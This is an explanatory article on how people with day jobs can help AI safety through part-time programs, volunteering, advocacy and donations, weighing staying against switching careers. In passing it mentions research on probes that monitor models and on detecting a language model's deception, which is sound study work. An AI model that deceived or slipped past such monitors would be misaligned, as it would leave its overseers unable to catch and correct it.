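# Contributing to AI safety part-time while keeping a day job

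## What does the advice say, and who gives it?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It covers technical research, policy, advocacy, communications and running the field's organisations. People who do it for a living work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government bodies. Many others share their worry but have careers in other fields. They can switch to AI safety, or keep their jobs and help through donations, volunteering, part-time research programs or weekend projects. Career advisers, grantmakers and campaigners have published guidance on that choice, and most of it urges people to switch if they can. Others argue that many of these people would do more good by keeping their jobs.

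*AI safety technical research*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides technical researchers into those who experiment on existing AI models and those who reason mathematically about future ones. Experimenters test models for dangerous abilities, study why a model behaves as it does, or design controls that would work even if the model were unsafe. Much of the field's other work needs no programming. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Samuel, a former safety scientist who writes as Ishual (2026), writes that he now runs the Canadian work of the campaign group ControlAI alone. Since July 2025 he has given over 200 briefings and reached more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 parliamentarians. Lawmakers mostly take meetings during office hours, when a volunteer with a day job is at work.

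People consider leaving good careers for AI safety because they think the stakes are very high and the time short. In *How to make a difference*, 80,000 Hours lists two dangers among the world's most pressing problems: humans losing control of autonomous AI systems, and dictators or others using AI to concentrate power. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, its cofounder Benjamin Todd said that forecasters he trusts had told him there might be a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research during 2026, and that Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic had argued for 60% by the end of 2028. Anyone who believes those numbers would expect to have only a few working years to affect the outcome. Some people conclude that they should quit now, though a short deadline also favours help that takes effect at once. Todd's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, remarked that making a donation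 is much quicker than getting a job.

### Two claims that people run together

Direct work is a job whose tasks themselves address the problem. A researcher who tests a model does direct work, and so does an accountant who keeps a safety nonprofit's books. Earning to give means keeping or taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income, which pays for other people's direct work. Todd writes that money lets you "transform your labour into someone else's labour".

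Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a software engineer leaves a well-paid job for a post at a safety nonprofit, and the runner-up would have done the work 90% as well. The engineer's move adds the remaining 10%, plus whatever good the runner-up now does elsewhere, minus the donations the engineer can no longer afford. Likewise, a donation achieves little if another funder would have filled the gap a month later.

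With these terms, we can distinguish two claims. The weaker one is that people who keep their jobs can still help, and the stronger one is that many of them help more that way than they would by quitting.

Hardly anyone in the field disputes the weak claim that people with day jobs can contribute something, since a single useful evening task or donation is enough to make it true. Vael Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots campaign groups have received far less money than other parts of the field and could put more to use within weeks. The groups wrote most of the article's summaries, so it is better evidence that they want help than that the help works.

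The strong claim compares staying with quitting, so it depends on where quitting leads. For someone who would never receive an offer, quitting leads to months of unpaid searching, so staying is clearly better. The claim is more interesting, and much harder to establish, for people who could get a job in the field but might still do more good in their current one. Someone who says "many should stay" could mean either group, so it helps to ask which.

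### The case for moving

Todd puts changing jobs first. He recommends taking a crash course in the field, talking to people at target organisations, and then applying to as many jobs and fellowships as possible. He suggests that people who don't get hired spend a year or two learning a useful skill at a startup, in government or in another cause. Contributing from an existing job is the last of his three approaches. He acknowledges that many positions attract a lot of applicants per place, but says 80,000 Hours has seen many people make dramatic career changes within months.

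Qureshi, in a summary of the interview, refers readers to a guide by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Beard thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can complete a pivot, an attempt to leave an existing career for a full-time AI safety job, within three months. The first steps fit into an ordinary working week. Readers spend about half an hour a day on essential texts until they could hold a 30-minute conversation at a conference and come across as someone who understands the core problems. They then test their fit with projects that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as a blog post about a think-tank report or a small data dashboard.

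Beard then advises people to work in public. In a survey of almost 40 AI safety organisations, employers stressed that applicants should publish what they make, because a hiring manager may have only minutes for each application. 80,000 Hours itself hired a man it found through a career-matching site he had built for the field. Beard suggests sending about a quarter of applications to dream jobs, half to jobs in the applicant's core focus, and most of the rest to safer jobs outside the field that build skills.

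Someone who keeps to the gentle pace of the opening steps is unlikely to finish within the three months. Beard puts the basic reading at a couple of dozen hours, which at half an hour a day takes about seven weeks, over half of the whole period. He also supports the method by observing that almost everyone he advised who found work had followed it, but this doesn't show how many others followed the same steps and found no work. Todd's "lots of examples" has the same gap.

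The figure also suits some jobs better than others. Todd is talking about operations, communications and policy when he says that people without a background in AI can get in within a couple of months. 80,000 Hours warns that preparing for research may take several years, although strong software engineers can apply at once and exceptionally talented people have crossed over from other quantitative fields in less than a year. As a rough test, Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Someone working ten hours a week would need 30 weeks to put in 300 hours.

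Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave more patient advice in 2023. He thought the biggest opportunities to help came from a full-time job "and/or the money you make from it", because people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else they do. This is a reason to doubt that a few tired hours in the evening can match a professional's week, but it also supports the choice of an engineer who is very good at a lucrative job and donates the earnings.

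Karnofsky also wrote that it is better, if necessary, to stay out of AI jobs while learning and waiting for a great fit than to rush into a mediocre one. He advised people to work about as hard as they would at any other job, because heroic effort tends to damage health and judgment. He still wanted people to build up the money, social support and state of mind that would let them switch when a big opportunity came, and he thought most people would find this very hard late in a career.

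### Advice for people who stay

Todd says people who do not change jobs can donate, explain the risks to others (even by correcting misconceptions on social media), and help build political support for a pause in AI development. He teases people who call AI the most pressing problem and then give to malaria charities. As an example of where money could help, he cites METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff told him they had about 30 promising projects but the capacity for only one or two in the next quarter. Karnofsky had seen few obvious places to donate in 2023, so the advice on donating has become more favourable to people with salaries. Yet alongside the METR example Todd says, "If you can change career, that will have an even bigger impact".

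Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, goes further in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*. He wrote it on 25 November for people who cannot switch to full-time work on AI safety, which he takes to be most people. He thinks the general public could together have a larger effect than the AI companies, through its influence on government. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they do not yet treat it as one of their most important issues. If they did, he argues, politicians who fear blame for a disaster would act. He also argues that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the machines they need come from a handful of factories.

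This argument is about millions of people, and it does not establish the strong claim for any one of them. Wiblin calls each person's effect modest, and he says one benefit of speaking up is that a listener may take a full-time role, where their work "can pack a huge punch". His case comes closest when he asks ordinary people to state their views online, to show journalists and officials what the public thinks. He says AI professionals are too few to do this alone. Here a nurse or a bricklayer has an advantage over a paid campaigner, but this one task takes little time, and the advantage does not settle how the nurse should spend the other forty hours.

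None of these writers defends the strong claim outright. Beard's evening projects lead to an application. Karnofsky offered his list of part-time options (talking to friends, studying, setting money aside, serving on a board) to people who were not ready for a full-time change "yet". Under the strong claim, the same activities are a lasting arrangement, so they have to be judged differently. A side project that teaches its author a lot and convinces an employer succeeds as a first step even if nobody uses it. Someone who plans to remain an accountant has to ask what the project achieves for other people.

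It also matters who gives the advice. 80,000 Hours aims to help people use their careers well, and in 2025 it narrowed its focus to AI. *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* lists connecting users with impactful roles in the field among the organization's priorities for that year. Its advisers know the job market well, and they mostly meet people who already want to change jobs.

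80,000 Hours has not reversed its position since May 2026. Its main guide for this audience, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, which it updated in September, still centres on jobs. The site's menu lists advocacy and grantmaking under AI-focused careers, and earning to give in a separate group of "other top paths". But the organisation now gives more attention to people who stay in their current jobs. Two signs of this are Wiblin's article and *What should you do next?*, a page that sorts readers by their present position. The page tells lawyers, teachers and financial professionals that they can have "tremendous influence" on how society handles AI if they learn about its risks, because many institutions and professions are only now working out what powerful AI means for them. It gives no example of anyone in these professions who has had such influence, and it does not compare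 that influence with what the same people could do in a safety job.

### Which readers each piece of advice suits

Beard's route costs students little because they have no salary to give up. Todd says that someone who starts university now might not have graduated if human-level AI arrives in 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore thinks young people should mostly plan for human-level AI to arrive somewhat later, and build skills for that. His multiples are guesses, but it is plausible that the experienced official could help more.

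By the same reasoning, a mid-career professional has less reason to wait, because a few more years of preparation would add less. Todd's advice to move now best fits professionals with experience in management, hiring, accounting or communications, which safety organisations say they lack. A lawyer or security specialist with standing in a field that AI is changing has more reason to look first at what they can do in their current job.

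A parent with a mortgage can follow Beard's early steps after the children are in bed. His later steps are harder because he recommends visiting a hub such as San Francisco, London or Washington, or moving there if possible. Karnofsky's advice to wait for a strong fit and build up savings in the meantime suits this parent better. Neither man says how long a household with dependants should be able to live on savings before a career change is reasonable. Wiblin asks the least of such a parent, only to pick one project and start it this week.

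There is little published advice for people near retirement. In *Suggestions for getting retiree / second career folks interested in AI Safety?*, forum user sjsjsj (2025) asked on behalf of a recent retiree who had strong business skills and a decades-old doctorate in electrical engineering and wanted a part-time project. Joseph Lemien replied that the retiree could check job boards weekly for part-time or flexible roles, offer organisations volunteer or modestly paid work, take an introductory course, or mentor others. Lemien's one condition was that he learn the field's basic ideas first. Part-time work could be this man's whole plan, since he had no salary at stake and no later career to prepare for, but sjsjsj described him as curious about AI safety and not yet persuaded that it deserved his time.

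## What can a few hours a week achieve?

Someone with a full-time job and a family might have five or ten free hours a week. They can spend them on one short project, a supervised program of about three months, or an open-ended commitment such as volunteering. For people who plan to keep their day job, the main test of this work is whether anyone else uses the result, which organisers rarely measure.

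### Weekend projects

BlueDot, which runs free courses on AI safety, has written a project guide for software engineers who have finished its technical course. BlueDot asks them to set aside 20 to 40 hours and work in sessions of two to four hours. It assumes they will finish within a week, for instance by working four hours a day for five days. An engineer with a job and time for two four-hour sessions each weekend would need three to five weekends.

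BlueDot suggests several kinds of project. An engineer can resolve two to five open issues (reported faults or requested improvements) in software that safety researchers use. Anthony Duong spent a few weekends doing this for TransformerLens, a library for studying the inner workings of language models. Others reproduce one finding from a published paper and add a small variation, or get a paper's code running again.

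Repairs are a better choice than replications for someone keeping their day job. If the maintainers accept a fix, later users of the library benefit whether or not the engineer ever applies for a safety job. A first replication mostly teaches the person who does it, and BlueDot tells readers not to chase a novel result, because good research taste takes months to develop. However, one reader commented that finding a paper that is broken but fixable could use up much of the time. BlueDot also wants at least one full day for the write-up, which leaves about 12 hours of a 20-hour project for the work.

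People who would rather not work alone can apply for BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. It is free, takes 25 hours, and includes a weekly one-hour check-in with an expert and about eight other participants. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons, partly so that skilled people can try safety research without disrupting their careers. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* describes one local site where 33 people turned up and 25 submitted a report, although most had never done safety research. The site cost about $310 per finished report, and the organiser was unpaid. The organiser thinks the impact of such a weekend comes mostly from what happens afterwards.

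AI coding agents have probably increased what an engineer can finish in a weekend, but the evidence is advice and anecdotes. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells people on a 30-hour sprint to leave all the coding to agents. Scientists told *Nature* that AI tools had drastically sped up their work, and some described alarming mistakes. Neither source compares similar projects done with and without agents. Paid researchers also have these tools. A simple fix that once waited months for a volunteer may now take the maintainer a few minutes, which lowers the volunteer's counterfactual impact. Volunteers may do more good by choosing a neglected question and checking the results carefully, but beginners find both hard.

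### Three-month programs

AI Safety Camp's 11th edition offered 27 public projects and ran them online from 12 January to 19 April 2026. Each team member agreed to work 10 hours a week and join a weekly meeting. Over 14 weeks, that is 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. A team of five therefore has about as many hours as one full-time employee works in four months, though coordination takes up some of them.

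The projects called for very different skills. One team planned to make short videos about losing control of AI and hoped to reach 1,000 subscribers. Another planned to contact hundreds of people and groups, including artists, teachers and religious leaders, who campaign against harms from AI. A technical team would study why probes (simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour) can fail on unfamiliar data. Applications closed on 23 November, seven weeks before the projects began, so people with jobs had to plan ahead.

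SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs participants with experienced mentors for three months of remote work. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week. According to SPAR's website, the range is 5 to 40 hours and the program is open to mid-career professionals. Over 13 weeks, 5 hours a week adds up to only 65 hours, and 20 hours a week adds up to 260, though few people could keep up that pace alongside a full-time job.

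The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, was designed for people who cannot leave their work, studies or families. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes the programme's first run, in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. Participants met for 14 full Saturdays and studied for about three and a half hours during most weeks. They used material from ARENA, a five-week full-time course, but had to leave some out because the whole course would have taken 25 weeks at their pace. Of the 21 people who started, 19 finished. On average, participants guessed that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the ARENA material on their own. Each had paid a bond of A$150, which the organisers returned with an extra A$15 on completion.

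TARA mainly teaches, whereas AI Safety Camp and SPAR also aim to produce research. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), one of its teams, made up of four people, spent about six weeks testing whether probes could detect deception by a language model. The team found the probes competitive with a second model acting as judge, and had a workshop submission ready by mid-February. This shows that people can do competent research part-time. But Apollo Research, a professional safety group, reached a similar result at about the same time, so the field would have had much the same answer without the team's work.

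Other teams had less to show. A group of 23 people who studied how models process numerical data reported only preliminary results. A campaign team handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people, but that count is weak evidence of how many they persuaded.

The best example of an effect beyond the participants themselves comes from a fundraising appeal by AI Safety Camp. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guessed that European standards then nearly complete would have been "a lot weaker" without it. He also guessed that the camp had brought forward his own full-time job in the field by at least a year, so even this example is partly about a move into full-time work.

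### Getting a place

Many SPAR applicants don't get a place. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got in, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of this difference may be because keener applicants, who apply to more projects, are also better prepared. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, so an applicant with a rare skill may have a better chance with a less famous mentor.

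Those percentages may now be too high. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, later reported 6,000 applications for one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If each application came from a different person, about one in ten would get a place. Kairos adds that many of the new applications seem weaker, so the odds for a strong candidate have probably fallen less.

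Most people with jobs can't do MATS, a selective research program with expert mentors, because it requires 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, normally in person in Berkeley or London, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Exceptionally strong candidates with other serious responsibilities can ask to do 20 hours a week. The full program pays a stipend of $19,200, which may help someone whose employer grants three months of unpaid leave.

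### What became of the participants

The main evidence on where a part-time program leads is a 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp by Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research. They looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp, all held online. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project and any follow-on work. Eight of the 21, or about 8% of all 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

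They also surveyed past participants and received 24 replies. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in starting their safety research, and another eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so Holton and Yagudin relied mainly on the tracking to estimate that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

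The cost estimate is based on an assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000. The lower budget with the higher success rate (10%) gives $6,000 per new researcher, and the higher budget with the lower rate (5%) gives $60,000. Neither figure includes the participants' own time. At 140 hours each, 100 people would put in 14,000 hours, or 1,400 to 2,800 hours for every new researcher. That is a large omission, although some of the time produced useful work or skills.

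The camp's organisers commissioned the study for $10,000 and commented on it before publication. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, although Holton investigated independently. Eight career changes is a small number to base a rate on, and some of those people might have entered the field anyway, since everyone who applies is already interested in AI safety. Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

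In the comments, a representative of MATS objected to comparing the cost of training a researcher with the cost of funding an existing one, because the field needs both. One of the camp's organisers agreed that the two programs serve different purposes. She rejected the idea of a single pipeline, because participants arrive at every stage and some come back. She also said the part-time format helps people with jobs who want to try safety research on the side.

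We can't learn much from the study about those people if they stay in their jobs. A nurse who did a useful camp project every winter but remained a nurse would add nothing to the count of new researchers. In the survey, 17 of the 24 respondents worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, but this figure doesn't separate full-time staff from hobbyists.

Later figures come from the organisers and mostly have the same limitation. AI Safety Camp's fundraising appeal lists dozens of jobs that alumni took and $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. Kairos used an AI agent to search for its alumni, checked the results by hand, and identified about 80 people in full-time safety roles. That total covers all its programs, including support for university groups, and Kairos doesn't say how many people took part overall. TARA's report is more useful for people who want to keep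 their jobs, because three participants found part-time safety roles through their projects.

Readers may want to check which programs are still running. In January 2026, the funding appeal *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* was seeking $126,000 for the next camp's basic costs and had raised nothing.

### Volunteering, politics and the workplace

Volunteering has no application season and often no end date. AISafety.info's *Volunteer* page gives the example of Mateusz Bagiński, who joined the site's team in September 2022. Over the next year, when he had time, he spent several hours a week improving its chatbot and moving its article database into Google Docs. *Volunteer projects*, a list on AISafety.com, includes requests for help with user testing, promotion and web development. Reliability matters a great deal, because a small organisation may save no time by having volunteers if it has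 to chase them.

AISafety.info argues that volunteers support important work that lacks funding. This reason to volunteer is weaker at organisations that can now afford staff. Kairos, for example, raised $50 million for two years and has been hiring for ten roles. If a volunteer does a task that such an organisation would otherwise pay for, it saves the wage, which is useful but easy to overrate. The grassroots groups that Gates described have much less money, so an unpaid organiser may make more difference there.

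Political work is open to people with no technical background. Writing to a legislator takes an evening, and canvassing for a candidate fits into a weekend. Kairos has noticed more of its participants canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety. A volunteer who takes a few days of leave to meet lawmakers could hold far fewer meetings than Samuel's 200 briefings in Canada, but would have the advantage over a paid campaigner from elsewhere of speaking as a constituent.

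The effect of this work is hard to judge, because a count of letters or briefings doesn't show whether they changed a lawmaker's vote. A campaign can also do harm. The announcement of the 2026 edition of AI Safety Camp cites a warning from the critic Anton Leicht that a mass movement for AI safety could look manufactured, fall under the control of powerful funders, or make incoherent demands. One team in that edition planned survey experiments to find messages that avoid some of these problems. A new volunteer would be wise to join a group with a specific request and learn its case well before speaking for it.

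Raising safety with one's present employer takes few spare hours, because most of it happens during the working day. Its effect depends on the employer. A purchasing manager at a hospital could insist on seeing test results before an AI system handles patient records. That would protect patients, but it would do little to prevent anyone losing control of a far more powerful system. Someone at an AI company, a regulator or a large insurer is closer to decisions that affect how developers behave. The 80,000 Hours claim that ordinary professionals can have "tremendous influence" is most plausible for people in such positions. They are likely to get further by raising a decision their employer has to make, such as what to require in a contract, than by circulating general warnings.

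### What holds spare-time work back

Someone who works ten scattered hours a week gets less done than a professional does in a quarter of a full-time week. BlueDot warns that the more people break up their time, the more of it they lose to switching between tasks. An engineer who returns to a problem after six days has to remember what the code does and why the last test failed. According to an earlier AI Safety Camp announcement, people who join two camp teams at once usually run out of time and drop one.

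Tiredness is harder to measure. A 40-hour job plus a camp project makes a 50-hour week for more than three months. TARA's results suggest that motivated people can manage something similar, since nearly all participants finished. However, 37% of finishers thought 14 weeks was a little too long. The participants had also chosen to apply, so a typical employee might find it harder.

Beginners need help from people who are also short of time. SPAR asks its mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week, and a mentor at the low end with several participants can give each of them very little. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on conversations with people from earlier camps, reports that participants got surprisingly little from mentors unless the mentors put in a lot of time. The camp has since begun accepting less experienced project leaders but expects them to work on the project alongside their team.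 This format lets it run many more projects.

Many employment contracts restrict outside work or give the employer rights to what an employee invents. In California, section 2870 of the Labor Code prevents employers from using a contract to claim an invention that an employee developed entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The protection does not apply if the invention relates to the employer's business or its actual or clearly anticipated research, or if it results from work the employee did for the employer.

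Those exceptions matter most to the people with the most relevant skills. An accountant in Los Angeles who writes a tool for testing language models at home is probably safe, while a machine-learning engineer at an AI company who writes the same tool may not be. Section 2870 covers only inventions, so it does not settle whether a contract can forbid a side project altogether, and the rules differ outside California. The engineer should get written permission before publishing any code and keep the project off the company laptop.

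## When does a salary do more good than a change of job?

Suppose Ann, a software engineer, could donate $50,000 a year to AI safety or do research that helps the field as much as an $80,000 donation. Ben, a teacher, could donate $5,000 or do research worth $60,000. Either of them could get the one research job available. The field gains $85,000 if Ann takes the job and Ben donates, but $110,000 if Ben takes it and Ann donates, so Ben should take it even though Ann is the better researcher.

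Ben has a comparative advantage in research, which means he gives up less than Ann by choosing it. The field loses a $5,000 donation if he does research and a $50,000 donation if she does. With two vacancies, both should do research, because each is worth more as a researcher than as a donor, and their combined contribution would be worth $140,000.

The answer also depends on who else has applied. Suppose a third applicant, Cara, could do research worth $58,000 and has nothing to donate. If Cara gets the only post while Ann and Ben keep their jobs, the total is $113,000, slightly more than if Ben had taken it. Ben's research would be worth $2,000 more than Cara's, but that is less than the donation he would give up.

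Applicants rarely know who would be hired in their place. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather hire you or receive, say, $30,000 a year from you. The answer is most useful when it comes from someone who has seen your work and knows the other candidates.

### What an extra dollar buys in late 2026

Ann's choice also depends on what her donation can buy. If richer donors already pay for the best projects, her $50,000 will go to something less useful. Suppose a donated dollar does only 40% as much good as before, while the value of research stays the same. Ann's research and Ben's donation are now worth $82,000 together, compared with $80,000 if Ben does the research and Ann donates, so Ann should take the single vacancy.

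Several funders already struggle to spend what they have, and much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out how much of that might go to charity. About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares through a scheme in which the company adds one or three more for each. *TechCrunch* estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add another $53 billion at $95 a share, but the price had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, then worth about $74 billion, into its own charitable fund. Its seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of their holdings, but the company described these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

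If 1% of the staff's pledges and the matching shares went to AI safety, that would be about $760 million at *TechCrunch*'s price. Ann would need 15,200 years to give as much. But nobody knows what percentage will go to the field. Anthropic has separately promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to causes such as a food bank, a winter shelter and the firefighters' toy program.

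The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by AsiaOne. Some will use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Even after the shares are sold, funders have to find good projects and people able to run them.

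For a few months, people with ordinary salaries can give money that many future millionaires can't yet give. Some safety groups would reportedly trade several dollars in two years' time for one dollar now, so an engineer with spare savings has good reason to give this winter. But this gives them little reason to plan on 20 years of earning to give, because nearly all of those donations would arrive after Anthropic's staff were free to make theirs.

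### Is METR short of money or people?

Newly rich Anthropic employees cannot fund every organisation. METR assesses the leading AI companies, so it refuses donations from their employees, including gifts that employees direct but other people make. It can accept a dentist's donation, but it doesn't depend on such gifts. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

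Todd gave METR's backlog of about 30 projects as a reason to donate. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that METR needs a lot of computing power and technical staff who could earn huge salaries making AI more capable. With more money, it could hire better people and run more experiments.

METR's Beth Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, similarly calls hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint. She says that fundraising limits recruitment "to some degree" because AI companies now pay so much. She put hiring first even though she was asking for donations and so had a reason to stress the value of money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits both keen candidates and generous donors for the hires METR made between March and June.

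METR therefore seems to be short of people, and money only partly relieves the shortage. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, 30 donors giving $10,000 a year each could pay for one. But their gifts add an engineer only if METR can find a good one who would accept that salary and whom it couldn't otherwise afford. A reader METR wants to hire would almost certainly help more by joining than by donating. Donations from everyone else are useful, but Todd himself said METR was far from the best opportunity he could think of.

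### Lobbying groups and candidates

One reader replied to Barnes that individual donors might do better to look at groups that big grantmakers can't easily support. Under US tax law, charities (501(c)(3)s) can lobby only a little and may not back candidates. Social-welfare groups (501(c)(4)s) can lobby without limit, but their donors get no tax deduction. Foundations must follow burdensome rules when they fund social-welfare groups, and most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can give them little or nothing. Much of the money from Anthropic's staff will probably have the same restrictions.

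The AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, by one count, while the largest safety group of this kind spent $310,000. The gap has since narrowed. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A small donor can therefore no longer assume that all safety lobbying is short of money.

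Advocacy still seems to have less money than it could use. Gates found this among grassroots groups, some of which are charities, so a group's tax status is only a rough guide to how badly it needs money. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience said he or she had found only one or two suitable safety jobs in up to a year of looking. If that is typical, donations may do more good than another applicant would, because they can create new posts. But not every group takes small donations, and ControlAI, where Samuel works, has been accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

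Small donors have the clearest advantage when they give to political candidates. The law caps what each person can give directly to a candidate's campaign, so one billionaire can't replace a thousand people who each give the maximum. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on this, has made a rough personal estimate that political donations do about five times as much good as donations to the best lobbying groups. But the donor's name becomes public, only US citizens and permanent residents can give, and a candidate who wins may still fail to pass any law on AI.

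### What the tax deduction is worth

The lost deduction matters less to ordinary donors than they might expect. For example, a donor with an income of $200,000 already itemises (lists deductions individually instead of taking the standard amount) and gives $10,000 to a charity. From 2026, the first 0.5% of income given to charity earns no deduction, so they can't deduct the first $1,000. At a tax rate of 24%, deducting the other $9,000 saves them $2,160, so the gift costs them $7,840.

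For the same cost, they could give $7,840 to a lobbying group, which would have to do about 28% more good per dollar to be the better choice. Someone who gives $1,000 or less in total gets no deduction either way, so they have no tax reason to prefer the charity.

The 0.5% rule appears in the IRS's *Updates to the 2026 Form 1040-ES (NR)* (2026), a notice about a US tax form for nonresidents. Taylor's *Ask the Editor, March 20* (2026) applies it the same way to ordinary itemisers. In her example, a donor with an income of $232,000 gives $14,000 and can deduct $12,840.

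People who take the standard deduction lose even less by giving to a lobbying group. They can deduct only up to $1,000 in cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple filing jointly, according to UF/IFAS's *New Rules for Charitable Tax Deductions* (2026). The Tax Adviser explains that the 0.5% floor does not apply to them. The richest donors lose most, though a separate limit reduces the value of their deductions from 37% to 35%.

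| Donor | Gift to a charity | Real cost | Extra good per dollar a lobbying group must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, standard deduction, 24% rate | $10,000 | $9,760 | 2% |
| Itemises, income $200,000, 24% rate | $10,000 | $7,840 | 28% |
| Itemises, income $5 million, top rate | $1 million | $658,750 | 52% |

These figures exclude state taxes and gifts of shares, which have their own rules. Based on them, donors with middling incomes seem to have a comparative advantage in funding lobbying, and the rich in funding charities. The difference is modest, though, and a donor who can't tell a good lobbying group from a bad one could easily lose more than 28% by choosing badly.

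### Is a safety career worth $5 million a year?

A university student who was choosing between safety research and business published an estimate in 2026 that one early-career safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5.1 million a year to the charities that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell looks for charities that save lives cheaply, mostly in poor countries. Hardly anyone could donate that much, so the estimate strongly favours research.

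The student starts with a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and supposes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done would cut that risk by a twentieth. A new graduate has 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives. Because beginners produce less, those years count as 1.7 years of average research, compared with a total of about 15,000 for the field. About 90 billion people are at stake, most not yet born, and GiveWell's charities save a life for about $4,000. The student values the whole career at $13.6 million. Matching it would take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years, because a child saved by a charity might still die in the catastrophe, or might have survived without the charity if AI ended poverty.

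The student accounts for the person the employer would otherwise have hired by counting only 30% of the researcher's work as additional, and describes that figure as a judgement call. But the estimate leaves out what that other person does instead, and the chance that the graduate never gets a safety job. It also assumes that research cannot backfire, whereas one critic argued that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making the technology easier to sell.

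The arithmetic also contains an error. The published inputs multiply to about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million, which is roughly half the stated total. The annual figure would then be about $2.5 million, still far more than most people earn, so the error matters less than the assumptions. The least certain assumption is the effect of doubling the research, which nobody has measured.

In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out two more mistakes. The student had attributed the 0.75% figure to the group, whose 2022 estimate was 25%, and had cited a January 2026 forecast that did not exist. The student left the article as it was but added a correction, which warns that other numbers are probably wrong too and that the piece is useful only to show what follows from a set of sceptical assumptions. Using 25% instead of 0.75% would make the value of the career about 33 times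 as high.

Even with perfect inputs, Ann could not use the estimate to decide whether to quit, because it compares working on AI safety with giving to global health, and she would give to AI safety. If a year of a beginner's research does as much good as giving $5.1 million to GiveWell's charities, a donor can do the same good by paying one extra beginner's salary. The estimate is a better argument for choosing AI safety over global health, whether with time or money, than for choosing a job over a donation.

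### Should earning to give be the default?

80,000 Hours doesn't think earning to give is usually the best way to have an impact, but says many people should consider it. It thinks the path suits people who are an excellent fit for a well-paid job and have no equally good alternative, and people who already do well in such a job and don't want to leave. People who earn to give typically donate 20% to 50% of their salary. 80,000 Hours also advises favouring earning to give in fields that lack money more than people. That advice still makes sense, but its page was last updated in March 2023, so readers can't use it to judge whether AI safety is such a field now.

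Jeff Kaufman was a software engineer at Google who, with his wife Julia Wise, gave about $2 million to charity over 13 years. In 2022 he left Google for a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. The couple now donate much less and expect most of their impact to come from their work. Kaufman's Google salary helped fund their donations, and he was still free to change jobs.

80,000 Hours also describes a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and volunteers for work that a charity could hire someone to do at the minimum wage. The lawyer could instead donate the fee from one more hour of legal work, which would pay for about 100 hours of the charity's work. This comparison is useful for anyone considering the volunteering options above, but it applies only to people who can earn more by working more hours, which salaried engineers usually can't.

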